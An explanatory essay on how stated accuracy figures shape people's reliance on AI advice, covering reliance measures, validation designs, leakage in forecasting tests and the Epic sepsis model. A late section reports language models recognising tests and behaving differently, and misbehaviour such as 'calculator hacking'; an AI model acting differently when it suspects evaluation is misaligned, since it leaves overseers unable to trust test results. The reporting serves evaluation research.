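# How stated evidence about an AI's track record shapes how much people rely on it

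## What is claimed, how reliance is measured, and what sensible reliance would be

Many AI systems give advice and leave the decision to a person. A program predicts that a borrower will default, or marks a scan as suspicious, and a loan officer or a doctor decides what to do. The benefit depends on the quality of the advice and on whether the person follows the right parts of it. People have usually been told something about the system's record, most often by its supplier or their employer. Researchers have run experiments that vary what people are told and measure how far they then follow the AI. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, an early large study, Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019) tested whether laypeople's trust in a model depends on its stated accuracy.

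Suppose a family doctor's practice has bought a program that sorts photographs of moles into harmless and suspicious. The supplier says the program is "90% accurate". This is its stated accuracy, the share of correct answers that users are told it gave in testing. The doctor doesn't know how many photographs the supplier tested, since nine right out of ten and 900 out of 1,000 are both 90%. She also doesn't know how many of the moles were harmless. If nine in ten were, a program that calls every mole harmless would score 90% and never find a cancer. The figure is also of little use to her until she has some idea of how she would score on the same photographs.

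The supplier may also say where the program comes from (its provenance), including which company built it, which clinics' photographs it was trained on, and whether a regulator has approved it. The supplier may describe how it tested the program, either on old photographs with the diagnoses already on file (retrospective validation) or on new patients, recording the program's answers before anyone knew the diagnosis (prospective validation). After some months of use, the doctor will have her own measure, observed accuracy, which is the share of the program's answers that were correct among patients whose diagnosis she later learned.

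What she does with all this is her reliance: acting on the AI's advice, whatever she might say about trusting it.

### The standard experiment

Most experiments on the subject use the judge-advisor system, a design psychologists built to study how people take advice from one another. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, credits the design to Sniezek and Buckley in 1995. The person is the judge and the AI is the advisor. The judge answers once before seeing the AI's advice and again afterward.

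In each trial of *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants read a profile of a person, made a yes/no prediction about that person and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw the AI's prediction with a plain-language explanation, and had to pick out the features the AI had highlighted to show that they had read it. Finally, they gave their prediction and confidence again. Nearly every measure of reliance is based on the difference between the two answers.

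To test how a claim about the AI's record affects reliance, the researcher randomly assigns participants to read one of two statements before the trials begin. Half read that the AI is, for example, 90% accurate, and half read that it is 60% accurate, but everyone gets the same advice. If the groups' reliance on that advice then differs by more than chance would explain, the statement caused the difference.

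Many experiments also pay people for being right. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, paid each participant £2.25 for taking part and up to £3 more for performance. Without a bonus, the easiest way through a long online study is to accept all the advice, or to ignore it and repeat the first answer. Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of experimental economics, builds on studies with such incentives because trust is hard to observe directly, and a choice that costs money if it goes wrong is a better proxy for trust than a stated opinion.

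Studies measure reliance in different ways. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer 30 reasoning questions, then discuss five of them with a chatbot for up to five minutes each before answering again. Biswas and colleagues instead asked people to choose, for each question, whether to answer it themselves or let the AI do it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured whether reliance was appropriate, and 20 of them collected a first answer before giving the advice. The review also found that 20 of the 22 used lay participants rather than practitioners or experienced AI users, so most of what the field knows about doctors or loan officers is extrapolated from members of the public recruited online.

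Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's advice can affect how much they rely on it. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) found that people who answered first accepted wrong advice more often than people who saw the advice straight away. An earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues had found the opposite. The level of reliance in any one study therefore depends partly on its procedure. Comparisons between groups in the same study are safer, since all the groups went through the same steps.

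### Counting reliance

A hypothetical participant gets 60 of 100 yes/no questions right on her own, and an AI gets 80 right. If their errors are independent, the AI is right on 80% of the questions she gets right and 80% of those she gets wrong. The questions then divide as follows.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Her first answer right | 48 | 12 |
| Her first answer wrong | 32 | 8 |

On a yes/no question, she and the AI give the same answer when both are right or both are wrong, so they initially agree on 56 questions and disagree on 44. Suppose she keeps her answer whenever the AI agrees with it, and switches to the AI's answer in 30 of the 44 disagreements. The AI is right in 24 of those 30 cases and wrong in 6. She ends with 78 correct answers. The next table scores her on the common measures, alongside one person who always follows the AI and another who never looks at it.

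| Measure | How to count it | Our participant | Always follows | Never looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the AI's, out of all answers | 86% | 100% | 56% |
| Switch fraction | Changes to the AI's answer, out of disagreements | 68% | 100% | 0% |
| Over-reliance, usual count | Wrong advice accepted, out of all wrong advice | 70% | 100% | 40% |
| Under-reliance, usual count | Right advice rejected, out of all right advice | 10% | 0% | 40% |
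| Relative AI reliance | Changes to the right answer, out of cases where only the AI was right | 75% | 100% | 0% |
| Relative self-reliance | Right answers kept, out of cases where only the person was right | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Correct final answers | | 78 | 80 | 60 |

The agreement fraction can overstate reliance. As the last column shows, somebody who never reads the advice still "agrees" with it 56% of the time, because two parties who are both fairly good at a task often give the same answer. The switch fraction avoids this problem by including only disagreements, and the two measures can differ widely. In the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, participants ended up agreeing with the AI on 73% of cases, but those who had answered first changed their minds in only 35% of disagreements.

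The next four measures take into account who was right, which neither fraction does. The usual counts of over-reliance and under-reliance also mistake coincidental agreement for reliance, so the person who never looks at the AI still gets 40% for over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis credit the two relative measures to Schemmer and colleagues, who proposed them in 2023 to avoid this problem. These measures drop every case where the first answer and the advice were both right or both wrong, because nobody can tell in those cases whether the person weighed the advice or simply thought the same thing.

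The middle column is odd too, because the person who always follows the AI has the worst possible score for over-reliance and the best final result of the three. So a high count of accepted errors can't show by itself that somebody relied on the AI too much. For over-reliance to mean relying too much, it has to be defined as following wrong advice more often than the available information justifies, and under-reliance as rejecting right advice more often than that information justifies. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) cites Fok and Weld's distinction between grading reliance by its outcome and grading it by its strategy. A doctor who follows a very good program may be using a good strategy even when one of the program's rare mistakes leads to a bad outcome.

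Numerical estimates need a different measure, because a person can move part of the way. The usual one is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone first guesses that a house will sell for £200,000, the AI says £240,000, and the person's final guess is £220,000. They moved £20,000 of the £40,000 towards the advice, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) notes that the weight can fall below 0 if people move away from the advice, or rise above 1 if they move past it, and that it becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first guess. For example, if the first guess were £239,000 and the AI still said £240,000, a final guess of £242,000 would give a weight of 3. If the first guess equals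 the advice, the formula divides by zero and the weight is undefined.

The average weight can be misleading because it combines people who ignored the advice with people who used it. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment on choosing a pension portfolio, the mean weight was 0.41. But 77 people, about one in five, did not change their portfolio at all, and the rest moved about halfway towards the AI's advice on average, with a mean weight of 0.51.

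### Why it is not enough to ask people whether they trust the AI

Many studies also include a questionnaire, which is easier to run than these measures. Yin and colleagues measured trust both by how often people revised a prediction to match the model's and by how much trust they reported. Studies that have compared the two kinds of measure found that they match poorly.

Spillner and colleagues asked 300 people to imagine working in a student support office. Each person saw the records of 15 students and predicted who would drop out, with advice from a simulated AI that was wrong about four of them. Afterwards they filled in a standard trust questionnaire. Reported trust correlated at 0.25 with both the agreement fraction and the switch fraction, so it accounted for roughly 6% (0.25 squared) of the variation in each. The two fractions correlated with each other at 0.70. People who said they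 knew little about the subject reported less trust in the AI but followed it about as often as anyone else.

In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, trust and agreement with the AI had a correlation of 0.425 across all participants. Within each of the three groups, which saw different kinds of explanation or none, the correlation was negative (−0.35, −0.35 and −0.17, the last too small to distinguish from zero). Groups that trusted the AI more also agreed with it more, but within a group, people who trusted it more tended to agree with it less. One participant's comment suggests how this could happen: "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Someone who distrusts an AI, looks up the sources and finds that it was right will end up agreeing with it.

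Trust and reliance also differ for more ordinary reasons. People may follow a system they dislike because they have nothing better to go on, or overrule one they admire because they happen to know the answer. Neither is necessarily a mistake. Whether it is one depends, as Irlenbusch argues, on the evidence about the system's performance. Measures of use or acceptance cannot settle that without a standard from outside the data.

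### What a user should do with an accuracy figure

In the earlier example, the participant is right 60% of the time and the AI is right 80% of the time. Suppose she knows only these two numbers. She can't tell an easy question from a hard one, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad.

It is tempting to think that an 80% AI deserves to be followed 80% of the time. Psychologists call this habit probability matching, and it loses points. If she follows the AI on a random 80% of questions and uses her own answer on the rest, she scores

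0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.76.

If she always follows the AI, she gets 80% of the questions right. Each time she uses her own answer instead, her chance of being right falls from 80% to 60%. The extra mistakes feel like independent judgement, which may be why overriding the AI comes so naturally.

But surely she should be more careful when she and the AI disagree? She should, a little. Write *a* for the AI's accuracy and *h* for hers. On a yes/no question, a disagreement means that exactly one of them is right. With independent errors, the AI is the one who is right with probability

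a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)] = 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.12) ≈ 0.73.

So a disagreement should lower her confidence in the AI's answer from 80% to about 73%. That is still much better than even odds, so she should switch to the AI's answer.

Independence is a strong assumption, since people and machines often get the same hard cases wrong. It matters less here because, however much their errors overlap, the share of questions that only the AI gets right exceeds the share that only she gets right by *a* − *h*, in this case 20 points. When they disagree and one of them is right, it is the AI 67% of the time if their correct answers overlap as little as the two figures allow, and every time if they overlap as much as possible. Somebody who knows only the two overall figures should therefore follow the AI whenever it is more accurate than they are, and not otherwise.

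Sensible reliance therefore switches from ignoring the AI to following it once its stated accuracy exceeds the person's own. Someone who is right 60% of the time should follow the AI whether its stated accuracy is 70% or 95%. Someone who is right 85% of the time should ignore it at 70% or 80% and follow it at 95%. If reliance rises gradually with stated accuracy in an experiment, we can't tell whether people are being sensible unless we know how accurate they were on their own.

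In practice people know more than their average accuracy. They are sure of some answers and guess at others, and that does justify something like a slope. Suppose our participant is 95% sure of one answer, her confidence is usually accurate, and the AI still has an 80% chance of being right on that question. If the AI disagrees, the formula gives it a 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.19), or about 17%, chance of being right, so she should keep her answer. She should switch only when the AI's accuracy exceeds her confidence. Raising the stated figure from 80% to 90% should therefore change her mind only on questions where she is between 80% and 90% sure.

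With numerical estimates, it is usually sensible to compromise between one's own guess and the advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* treats a 50% weight on the advice as generally rational if the advice is honest and independent of one's own guess. Two equally good guesses tend to err in different directions, so averaging them cancels part of the error. Better advice should count for more. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* writes the weight as r / (1 + r), where r is how precise the person thinks the advice is compared with their own estimate. Equal precision gives a weight of one half, and advice that is three times as precise gets three quarters. A mean weight of 0.41, as in the pension experiment, would be about right for people who think the AI is slightly worse than they are, but too low for anybody with good evidence that it is better.

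### How far a record should move a belief

So far the user has simply known that the AI is right 80% of the time. Real users have a claim, and some expectation from before they heard it. The usual way to combine the two, which Biswas and colleagues use as their benchmark, treats the earlier expectation as if it were a small test that the user had already seen:

new estimate = (S·p₀ + c) / (S + c + f)

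Here p₀ is the accuracy the user expected before seeing the new evidence, and S is the strength of that expectation, measured in imaginary test cases. A user with S = 10 holds the expectation about as firmly as if it were based on ten earlier answers. The new evidence contains c correct answers and f false ones.

Let the family doctor expect an accuracy of 60% from a program of this sort, with S = 10. If the supplier tested it on ten photographs and it got nine right, her estimate should be

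(10 × 0.6 + 9) / (10 + 9 + 1) = 15 / 20 = 0.75.

If it got 900 right out of 1,000, the estimate should be

(6 + 900) / (10 + 900 + 100) = 906 / 1,010 ≈ 0.90.

The supplier can print "90% accurate" after either test. Her estimate of the program's accuracy should be halfway between what she expected and 90% after the small test, but very close to 90% after the large one. If she is right 80% of the time herself, she should therefore keep to her own judgement after the small test and follow the program after the large one. To know which to do, she needs the number of cases as well as the percentage.

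The weak point is the value of S, because people don't have such a number in mind. With S = 5 the small test should take the doctor to 0.80, and with S = 20 only to 0.70, so two reasonable people can read the same thin evidence differently. After a thousand cases, S = 5, 10 and 20 all give 0.89 or 0.90. To estimate S, Biswas and colleagues asked each participant what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right, and what they would believe if it were wrong. Under the rule, those two beliefs differ by 1 / (S + 1). The doctor should say about 64% and 55%, a gap of one eleventh, which implies S = 10. When people's answers made no sense on this scale, the researchers used 5, 10 or 20 instead, and their main result barely changed.

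The rule also assumes that the test cases resemble the user's own. If the supplier chose clear photographs from one hospital, a doctor with a cheap camera should count 900 right answers on them as fewer than 900. How many fewer depends on how the supplier ran the test.

### Following too much, and following at the wrong moments

A user can have an accurate idea of the AI's record and still use it badly. Guo and colleagues built their framework to separate two problems, a mistaken view of how good the AI is in general and a failure to see where it is good. They object that the common definition of appropriate reliance, accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, mixes the two. The definition also leads to contradictions. In several studies where a person working with an AI did worse than the AI alone, most of the loss came from accepting the AI's mistakes, even though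 the overall result suggests the person should have followed it more.

Their method starts from two reference scores. The baseline is the score a perfectly rational user would get by always following whichever is better overall, the AI or their own first answer. The benchmark is the score the same user would get by choosing between the two separately on each question, using all the information on the screen. The difference between these scores is the most that combining the person and the AI can add.

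In the running example, the baseline is 80. For the benchmark, suppose an attentive person could tell that 30 of the 44 disagreements are on unfamiliar subjects and 14 are on familiar ones. The AI is right in 27 of the 30 unfamiliar cases but only 5 of the 14 familiar ones. An ideal user follows the AI on the unfamiliar subjects and keeps her own answer on the familiar ones, so she gets 48 + 27 + 9 = 84.

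Our participant followed the AI in 30 of the 44 disagreements, and so does the ideal user. Her overall level of reliance is exactly right. She still scored 78, six points short, because she followed it on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues call this discrimination loss: the gap between a person's score and the best score anyone could reach while following the AI equally often. The person who always follows the AI scores 80 and has no discrimination loss, since someone who accepts everything has no choices left to get wrong. The four missing points are reliance loss, the price of following the AI too often or too seldom overall. Someone who never follows it scores 60, and all 24 missing points are reliance loss. (Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the distance between baseline and benchmark, so that they can compare different experiments.)

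They measure these losses in points of accuracy rather than in the percentage of advice followed, because people can follow advice far too often or too rarely and still lose little accuracy. In the dropout experiment by Spillner and colleagues, participants who answered before seeing the AI's advice were right 67% of the time in those first answers, and the AI was right 73% of the time. Always switching to the AI's answer would therefore have raised their accuracy by only six points on average, compared with never switching.

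Bansal and colleagues ran an experiment in which people answered questions from a law school admission test with an AI that was about as good as they were. They suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues re-analysed the experiment and found that participants did follow the AI too often, but that this barely hurt their performance. Nearly all the loss came from accepting the advice on the wrong questions, and correcting people's general opinion of the AI would not have recovered much of it.

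That limits what a stated accuracy can do. It can set the default, but because it is the same number for every question, it can't identify the familiar subjects on which the AI is weak. The person who never looks at the AI is right 60% of the time. Telling her that the AI is right 80% of the time could raise her score from 60 points to 80. Gaining the last four points requires information about particular cases.

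One result does not fit this division well. Guo and colleagues also re-analysed an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Some saw the AI's verdict with a heatmap explaining it, and others saw the verdict with a statement of the AI's accuracy. Reliance loss was similar in the two groups, but discrimination loss was lower among those who saw the accuracy figure. The experiment is not a strong test, because the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal user would have gained very little by overruling it. Still, a single accuracy figure can help people decide individual cases. A person who knows that the AI is right 80% of the time can compare that figure with her confidence in her own answer, and overrule the AI only when her confidence is higher.

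## What retrospective and prospective validation can each show

The supplier of the mole program could test it on old photographs or new patients, and there are several ways to do each. The table lists the main designs, roughly in order of how much each shows about later use.

| Design | What the testers do | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | Score the program on the cases it learned from | How well it fits those cases, which it may simply have memorised |
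| Held-out split | Set aside a random part of a collection, train on the rest, score the part set aside | Performance on new cases from the same source |
| External validation | Use cases from a place or population that supplied no training data | Whether performance carries over to somewhere else |
| Later data | Use recorded cases from after the training period | Whether performance has lasted up to now |
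| Silent prospective running | Let a fixed program score new cases live, hide the scores from staff, add the outcomes as they arrive | Performance under working conditions, before the program can influence anyone |
| Randomised trial of outcomes | Let chance decide which patients or clinics get the program, then compare what happens to the patients | Whether using the program does any good |
| Monitoring in use | Keep scoring the program after adoption | Whether performance holds, now that people act on the answers |

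The order is only rough, because old records from another country and new records from the same clinic test different things, and a program can pass one test and fail the other. Developers often use cross-validation, which repeats the held-out split with a different part set aside each time and averages the results. Despite its name, it uses only data from the original collection. Only the randomised trial measures the patients' results instead of the program's answers. A program can be right nearly every time and still not help any patients if the doctor had already spotted the same moles.

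### Cases that are hard to classify

A test is prospective if the program's answer was fixed before the outcome was known, and retrospective if it was fixed afterwards. If a hospital runs a locked program, which nobody may change, on last year's records, the test is retrospective. It may also be external and use later data, which makes it much better than a held-out split, but the testers could see how every case had ended when they chose which wards and months to include and which cases to exclude. If the program had instead run in the background all last year and stored each patient's score at the time, the test would be prospective, even if researchers opened the file only this year.

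With language models, it is easier to mistake a retrospective test for a prospective one. Asking a model today to "forecast" last year's election is a retrospective test, even if the prompt tells it to pretend not to know the result. The model may have seen the result in its training text. If its training ended before the election and it can't search the web, it can't have memorised the result, but the tester still chose the question knowing what had happened.

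Sports matches allow a clean prospective test. Schröder (2026), in *LLM-SoccerArena*, had seven language models forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 football World Cup, and stored each forecast with its time and the model's version before anyone knew the result. *WorldCup Arena* (2026), which describes a similar exercise with six models, argues that leakage is impossible in such a test because the answer doesn't exist yet.

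*ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) falls between retrospective and prospective validation. While 150 prediction-market questions were open, its system searched the web every two days and saved what it found. The test is retrospective because language models read the saved pages in order and made forecasts after the outcomes were known. But the four models compared were all released before the questions opened, and they saw only pages saved while the questions were open, so they knew no more than a live forecaster would have.

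### Leakage

Leakage means that information about the answer reaches the program by a route that won't exist in real use. Tao and colleagues could measure it directly. After the events, they reran two of the original searches for each of 60 of their questions, using the search services' own date filters to exclude later pages. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model, then made forecasts from the new results and from the saved originals.

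The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The model scored 0.224 using pages saved live and 0.137 using the same search service's filtered results after the event. Its lead over always forecasting 50% grew from 0.026 to 0.113, although it had not become any better at forecasting. With another search service it scored 0.080, and that service's filtered results came close to revealing the outcome for 92% of the questions. Many pages carry no date, and others keep their old date after an editor has replaced a match preview with the final score.

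People who build forecasting systems know that answers can leak into tests on past questions. Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026) interviewed prizewinners from an AI forecasting competition for *Programming Prescience*, and only two builders described testing on past questions. One of them had checked the logs and found that an archived article had changed after the event, just enough to give the model a hint about the outcome.

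Even the choice of questions can leak information about the answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a company that shuts down. Reporters then write less about it, so a test built from later news will contain few questions about its results. A forecaster who knows how the tester made the questions can infer that a company probably survived if the test asks about its results.

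The other route is the model's memory, and even a vague memory of the outcome can greatly improve the score. Suppose a model with no memory of an event would have given it a 40% chance, and the event happened. The error is 0.6 and the Brier score is 0.36. If a trace of the result in the training data moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the error falls to 0.3 and the Brier score to 0.09, a reduction of three quarters. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) gives the general rule that if memory moves the forecast a share *w* of the way to the outcome, the Brier score falls by a share *w*(2 − *w*). Telling the model to disregard what it learned later doesn't solve the problem because, as *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) argues, language models can't reliably tell which parts of their knowledge date from when.

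To check for leakage, where a model has already seen the answers in training, researchers usually compare its scores on events before and after its training ended. Zhang and Stadie show that this check doesn't work. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved after their training ended, so memory could not help, and four of the five still did better on the earlier questions in that set. A model can legitimately predict events in the months just after its training better than events a year later, and the resulting drop in scores looks the same as one caused by leakage.

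To measure the effect of leakage, the researchers trained two copies of one model on the same documents, except that one copy's documents included the outcomes of the test questions. On questions where that copy had seen 64 such documents, its Brier score was better than the other copy's by 0.063 on average. On questions where it had seen none, the copies did equally well. The researchers' audit of commercial models flagged GPT-5.5 and found no significant sign of leakage in five others whose scores had looked suspicious. The result for those five is only moderately reassuring, because the audit could reliably detect leakage only if it improved the Brier score by about 0.05 or more, which is not far below the effect of 64 documents.

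### Picking the winner

Suppose a supplier builds 20 versions of the mole program, all of them truly 70% accurate, and tests each on 100 photographs. Luck alone spreads the scores out, with a standard deviation of

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 0.046,

or 4.6 points. The best of 20 such scores lies nearly 1.9 standard deviations above the average, so the winner will typically score between 78% and 79%. The supplier can report that figure without telling a single lie, and the next 100 patients will bring the program back to about 70%. Any one version has less than a 2% chance of scoring 80% or more. The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 28%.

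The calculation assumes that the versions make their mistakes independently. Twenty small variations on one program make mostly the same mistakes, so the best of them gains less from luck. A larger test also reduces this gain, and with 1,000 photographs the winner would score about 73%. The supplier can remove the gain by choosing the winner on one set of cases and reporting its score on another that nobody has used. A buyer who sees only the winning figure can't tell whether the supplier did this, or how many other versions it tested.

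### Cases unlike the user's own

A held-out split guards against memorising individual cases. It doesn't guard against learning something that is true only of the collection.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured the difference for safety classifiers, programs that flag malicious requests to an AI model. Fomin gathered 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 requests. Several contained only malicious requests and several only harmless ones, including a collection of emails from the energy company Enron. A classifier can score well on these datasets by learning that anything resembling an Enron email is harmless. A held-out split doesn't reveal this shortcut, because Enron emails appear in both the training and test data. So Fomin also trained the classifier on all the datasets but one and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset.

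The main measure was the AUC, the chance that the program gives a randomly chosen malicious request a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect program would get 1. Cross-validation gave 0.996, and testing on left-out datasets gave 0.912. Across four underlying language models, the drop ranged from 8 to 16.5 points. For single datasets, the drop in accuracy ranged from trivial (97.9% to 96.7%) to severe (94.5% to 69.1%). The cause of the gap isn't settled. Shortcuts are an obvious possible explanation, since a second classifier could tell which dataset a request came from 96.6% of the time, but disabling 14 of the shortcuts that Fomin had identified barely changed the result.

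*Principles from Clinical Research for NLP Model Generalization* (Elangovan, He and colleagues, 2023) discusses an older case in which a program did much worse on new data than on its test set. The program searched medical abstracts for a particular kind of interaction between proteins. On the test set, 62.5% of the interactions it reported were real. When experts checked 30 of its confident reports from new abstracts, six (20%) were right. The program seems to have relied heavily on surface patterns, such as how far apart the protein names were in the text.

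The best field-wide figures come from lie detection. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, combined results from 3,653 programs that classify statements as true or deceptive. After adjusting for the type of program and data, they estimated accuracy at 81% to 82% when the test cases came from the same dataset as the training cases, and 76% when they came from a different one. Only 24% of the programs they reviewed had been tested on independent data. These are mostly comparisons between different programs in different studies, so the gap is less certain than Fomin's, which compares the same method on both tests.

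Loconte and colleagues also found an effect of similar size from how researchers determined who was lying. Accuracy was nearly six points higher when researchers had only told people to lie or tell the truth, and could not check what they said, than when the statements were verifiable. Neither external nor prospective testing would remove that problem, since both score the program against whatever labels the testers have.

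### Conditions that change

Investors test a strategy retrospectively with a backtest, which applies the strategy's rules to old market data to calculate what it would have earned. Finance has unusually good data on how well backtests predict real returns, because the strategies are then traded with real money. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests*, compared backtested and live returns for 1,726 strategies that ten financial institutions sold to large investors. Liu's employer, an asset manager, provided the data. After Liu adjusted all returns to the same level of risk, the strategies returned an average of 4.1% a year in the last 12 months of the backtest and 1.0% in the first 12 months of live trading.

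Much of the difference came from timing. Liu grouped similar strategies and compared each group's performance just before a launch with its long-run average. Strategies launched after the poorest conditions did about 0.8 points better live than in the backtest, while those launched after the best conditions did roughly 3.5 to 4.5 points worse. The backtests in the second case had included a good year for that whole type of investment, which did not continue.

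The backtests had some predictive value. Other things equal, a strategy whose backtest was ten points better than another's went on to earn about 1.4 points more. When Liu measured live performance against similar strategies, the difference shrank to about a third of a point.

The true gap is probably larger, because the data exclude strategies that institutions backtested but never launched. These findings don't transfer directly to AI systems. *FinForesight* (2026), a benchmark of AI research systems in finance, says it is unclear whether even carefully controlled backtests reflect live forecasting across financial tasks.

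### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs start to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The journal *JAMA Internal Medicine* published an external validation in 2021, and several more followed. The results were mostly poor. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in such tests, so in at least one the model did worse than guessing.

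Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) suggest several reasons in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, including that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors give antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the model could get credit for flagging cases that doctors had already noticed.

Epic replaced the model with version 2, which came out in November 2022 and learns from each hospital's own records, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Epic reported AUCs between 0.83 and 0.86 from three sites. Wong and colleagues then tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, using scores the software had calculated live every 15 minutes. They found AUCs of 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92. The old version, which ran silently alongside, had AUCs between 0.65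 and 0.84.

The developer's figure held up, but every site had first tuned the model on its own past patients. Under the strict definition, this was therefore a prospective validation but not an external one, and it can't show how well the model performs without local tuning.

The AUC also leaves out a lot. To compare the sites, the researchers retrospectively found the alert threshold that would have caught 60% of the sepsis cases at each one. It was 14 out of 100 at one site and 37 at another, and a hospital setting its threshold in advance could not have known which to pick. At those thresholds, only 13% to 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis. The AUC fell to between 0.72 and 0.83 on the same data when the researchers scored every 15-minute prediction separately instead of each patient's whole stay.

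Version 2 sent real alerts during the study, so doctors could react to them. An alert may lead a doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics. In this study, those orders counted as a suspected infection and, together with signs of organ trouble, as sepsis. An alert could therefore contribute to the diagnosis that made it count as correct. But if a doctor acts on a correct warning and the patient never develops sepsis, the warning counts as a false alarm. Records from before the tool was introduced contain neither effect, so a retrospective test on them can't predict how the tool will score once people respond to it.

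Wong and colleagues think the distortion was small, because sepsis rates stayed at their historical level and the hospitals had already been getting alerts from the old version. They would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts. They also did not test whether the alerts saved lives, which would take a different study.

### Models that recognise a test

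A program that assesses photographs of moles cannot distinguish a test photograph from a patient's, but recent language models sometimes detect that they are being tested and may then behave differently. Researchers call this detection evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that it can bias test results in either direction, because a model may behave well when it has detected a test, or badly when it has concluded that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

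A test can still be informative when the model suspects it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that some tasks are so unusual that a model might suspect a test even in real use. If the same tasks do come up in real use, the model is equally suspicious in both settings, so the test remains a fair guide to its behavior.

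Some developers now check for this in reports on their own models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the Beam model mentions being tested, both in the developer's safety tests and on prompts from ordinary use. The rates were similar except in tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its rules. The method detects only suspicions that the model states.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares predictions from OpenAI's pre-release method with what happened after release. The team took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. They counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies and used the rates as predictions. Models showed far fewer signs of recognising a test in these conversations than in traditional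 evaluations. For GPT-5.4, the team made the test blind by fixing its predictions before looking at the real rates. The test was still not quite prospective, because the team had updated the method after the model's release.

Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst was too low by a factor of 21. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of a trick that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, but the real rate was 35.2. Overall, the method did no better than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the last one. It was much more useful for misbehaviour whose rate had changed by at least half, where it got the direction right 92% of the time, against 54% for OpenAI's existing tests on the categories where both applied.

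### What a prospective test leaves open

A prospective test can be too small to measure accuracy precisely. If the mole program gets 18 of its first 20 patients right, the usual 95% interval for its true accuracy runs from 68% to 99%. Testing it on a thousand old photographs would narrow the interval to about four points, but we wouldn't know how well those photographs represent future patients.

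A validation result may also come from one unusual place or period. If Wong and colleagues had studied only their best site, they would have reported an AUC of 0.92, and if they had studied only their worst, 0.82. *WorldCup Arena* tested models on a single tournament, and they did 20 to 44 points better on questions about the tournament as a whole than on single matches. A supplier can also run several silent trials and publish only the best.

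A prospective test applies only to the version tested. In August 2025, 95 organisations were using version 2 of Epic's model and more than 100 were still using the original. A doctor who reads that "the Epic sepsis model" did well in a prospective study needs to know which version her hospital runs. Slow tests make this problem worse. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* notes that a live test of forecasting can take months or years, and by then the supplier may have released a newer version. Developers will keep using retrospective tests because they can cover ten years of rare cancers in an afternoon and compare two programs on exactly the same cases.

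### How much to take off

If an accuracy figure comes from a held-out split, with no sign of leakage and no information about discarded versions, subtracting five to ten points is a reasonable start. The average gap in lie detection is five points, and accuracy fell by far more than ten on several of Fomin's datasets. Both sets of figures come from programs that classify text, so applying them to photographs of moles is an extrapolation. A smaller reduction is reasonable for a locked program that has done equally well at several outside sites, and a program tuned to the user's own site may need none, as with version 2 of the sepsis model.

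If a model may have seen the answers, readers can't correct its score by a standard amount. The same model, on the same questions, looked better by 0.087 with one search service's date filter and by 0.144 with another's. A reader who doesn't know which service the tester used can't tell how much to correct the score.

Liu proposes predicting a strategy's live return by taking about 14% of its backtested return, then subtracting five points for every standard deviation by which conditions before the launch were better than usual. A backtested return of 12% after a year 1.5 standard deviations better than usual becomes a forecast of about −6%. Discounting for good conditions is sound, but five points looks too harsh. If conditions follow a bell curve, the best and worst fifths are nearly three standard deviations apart, so Liu's gap of four to five points between them implies a discount of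 less than two points per standard deviation.

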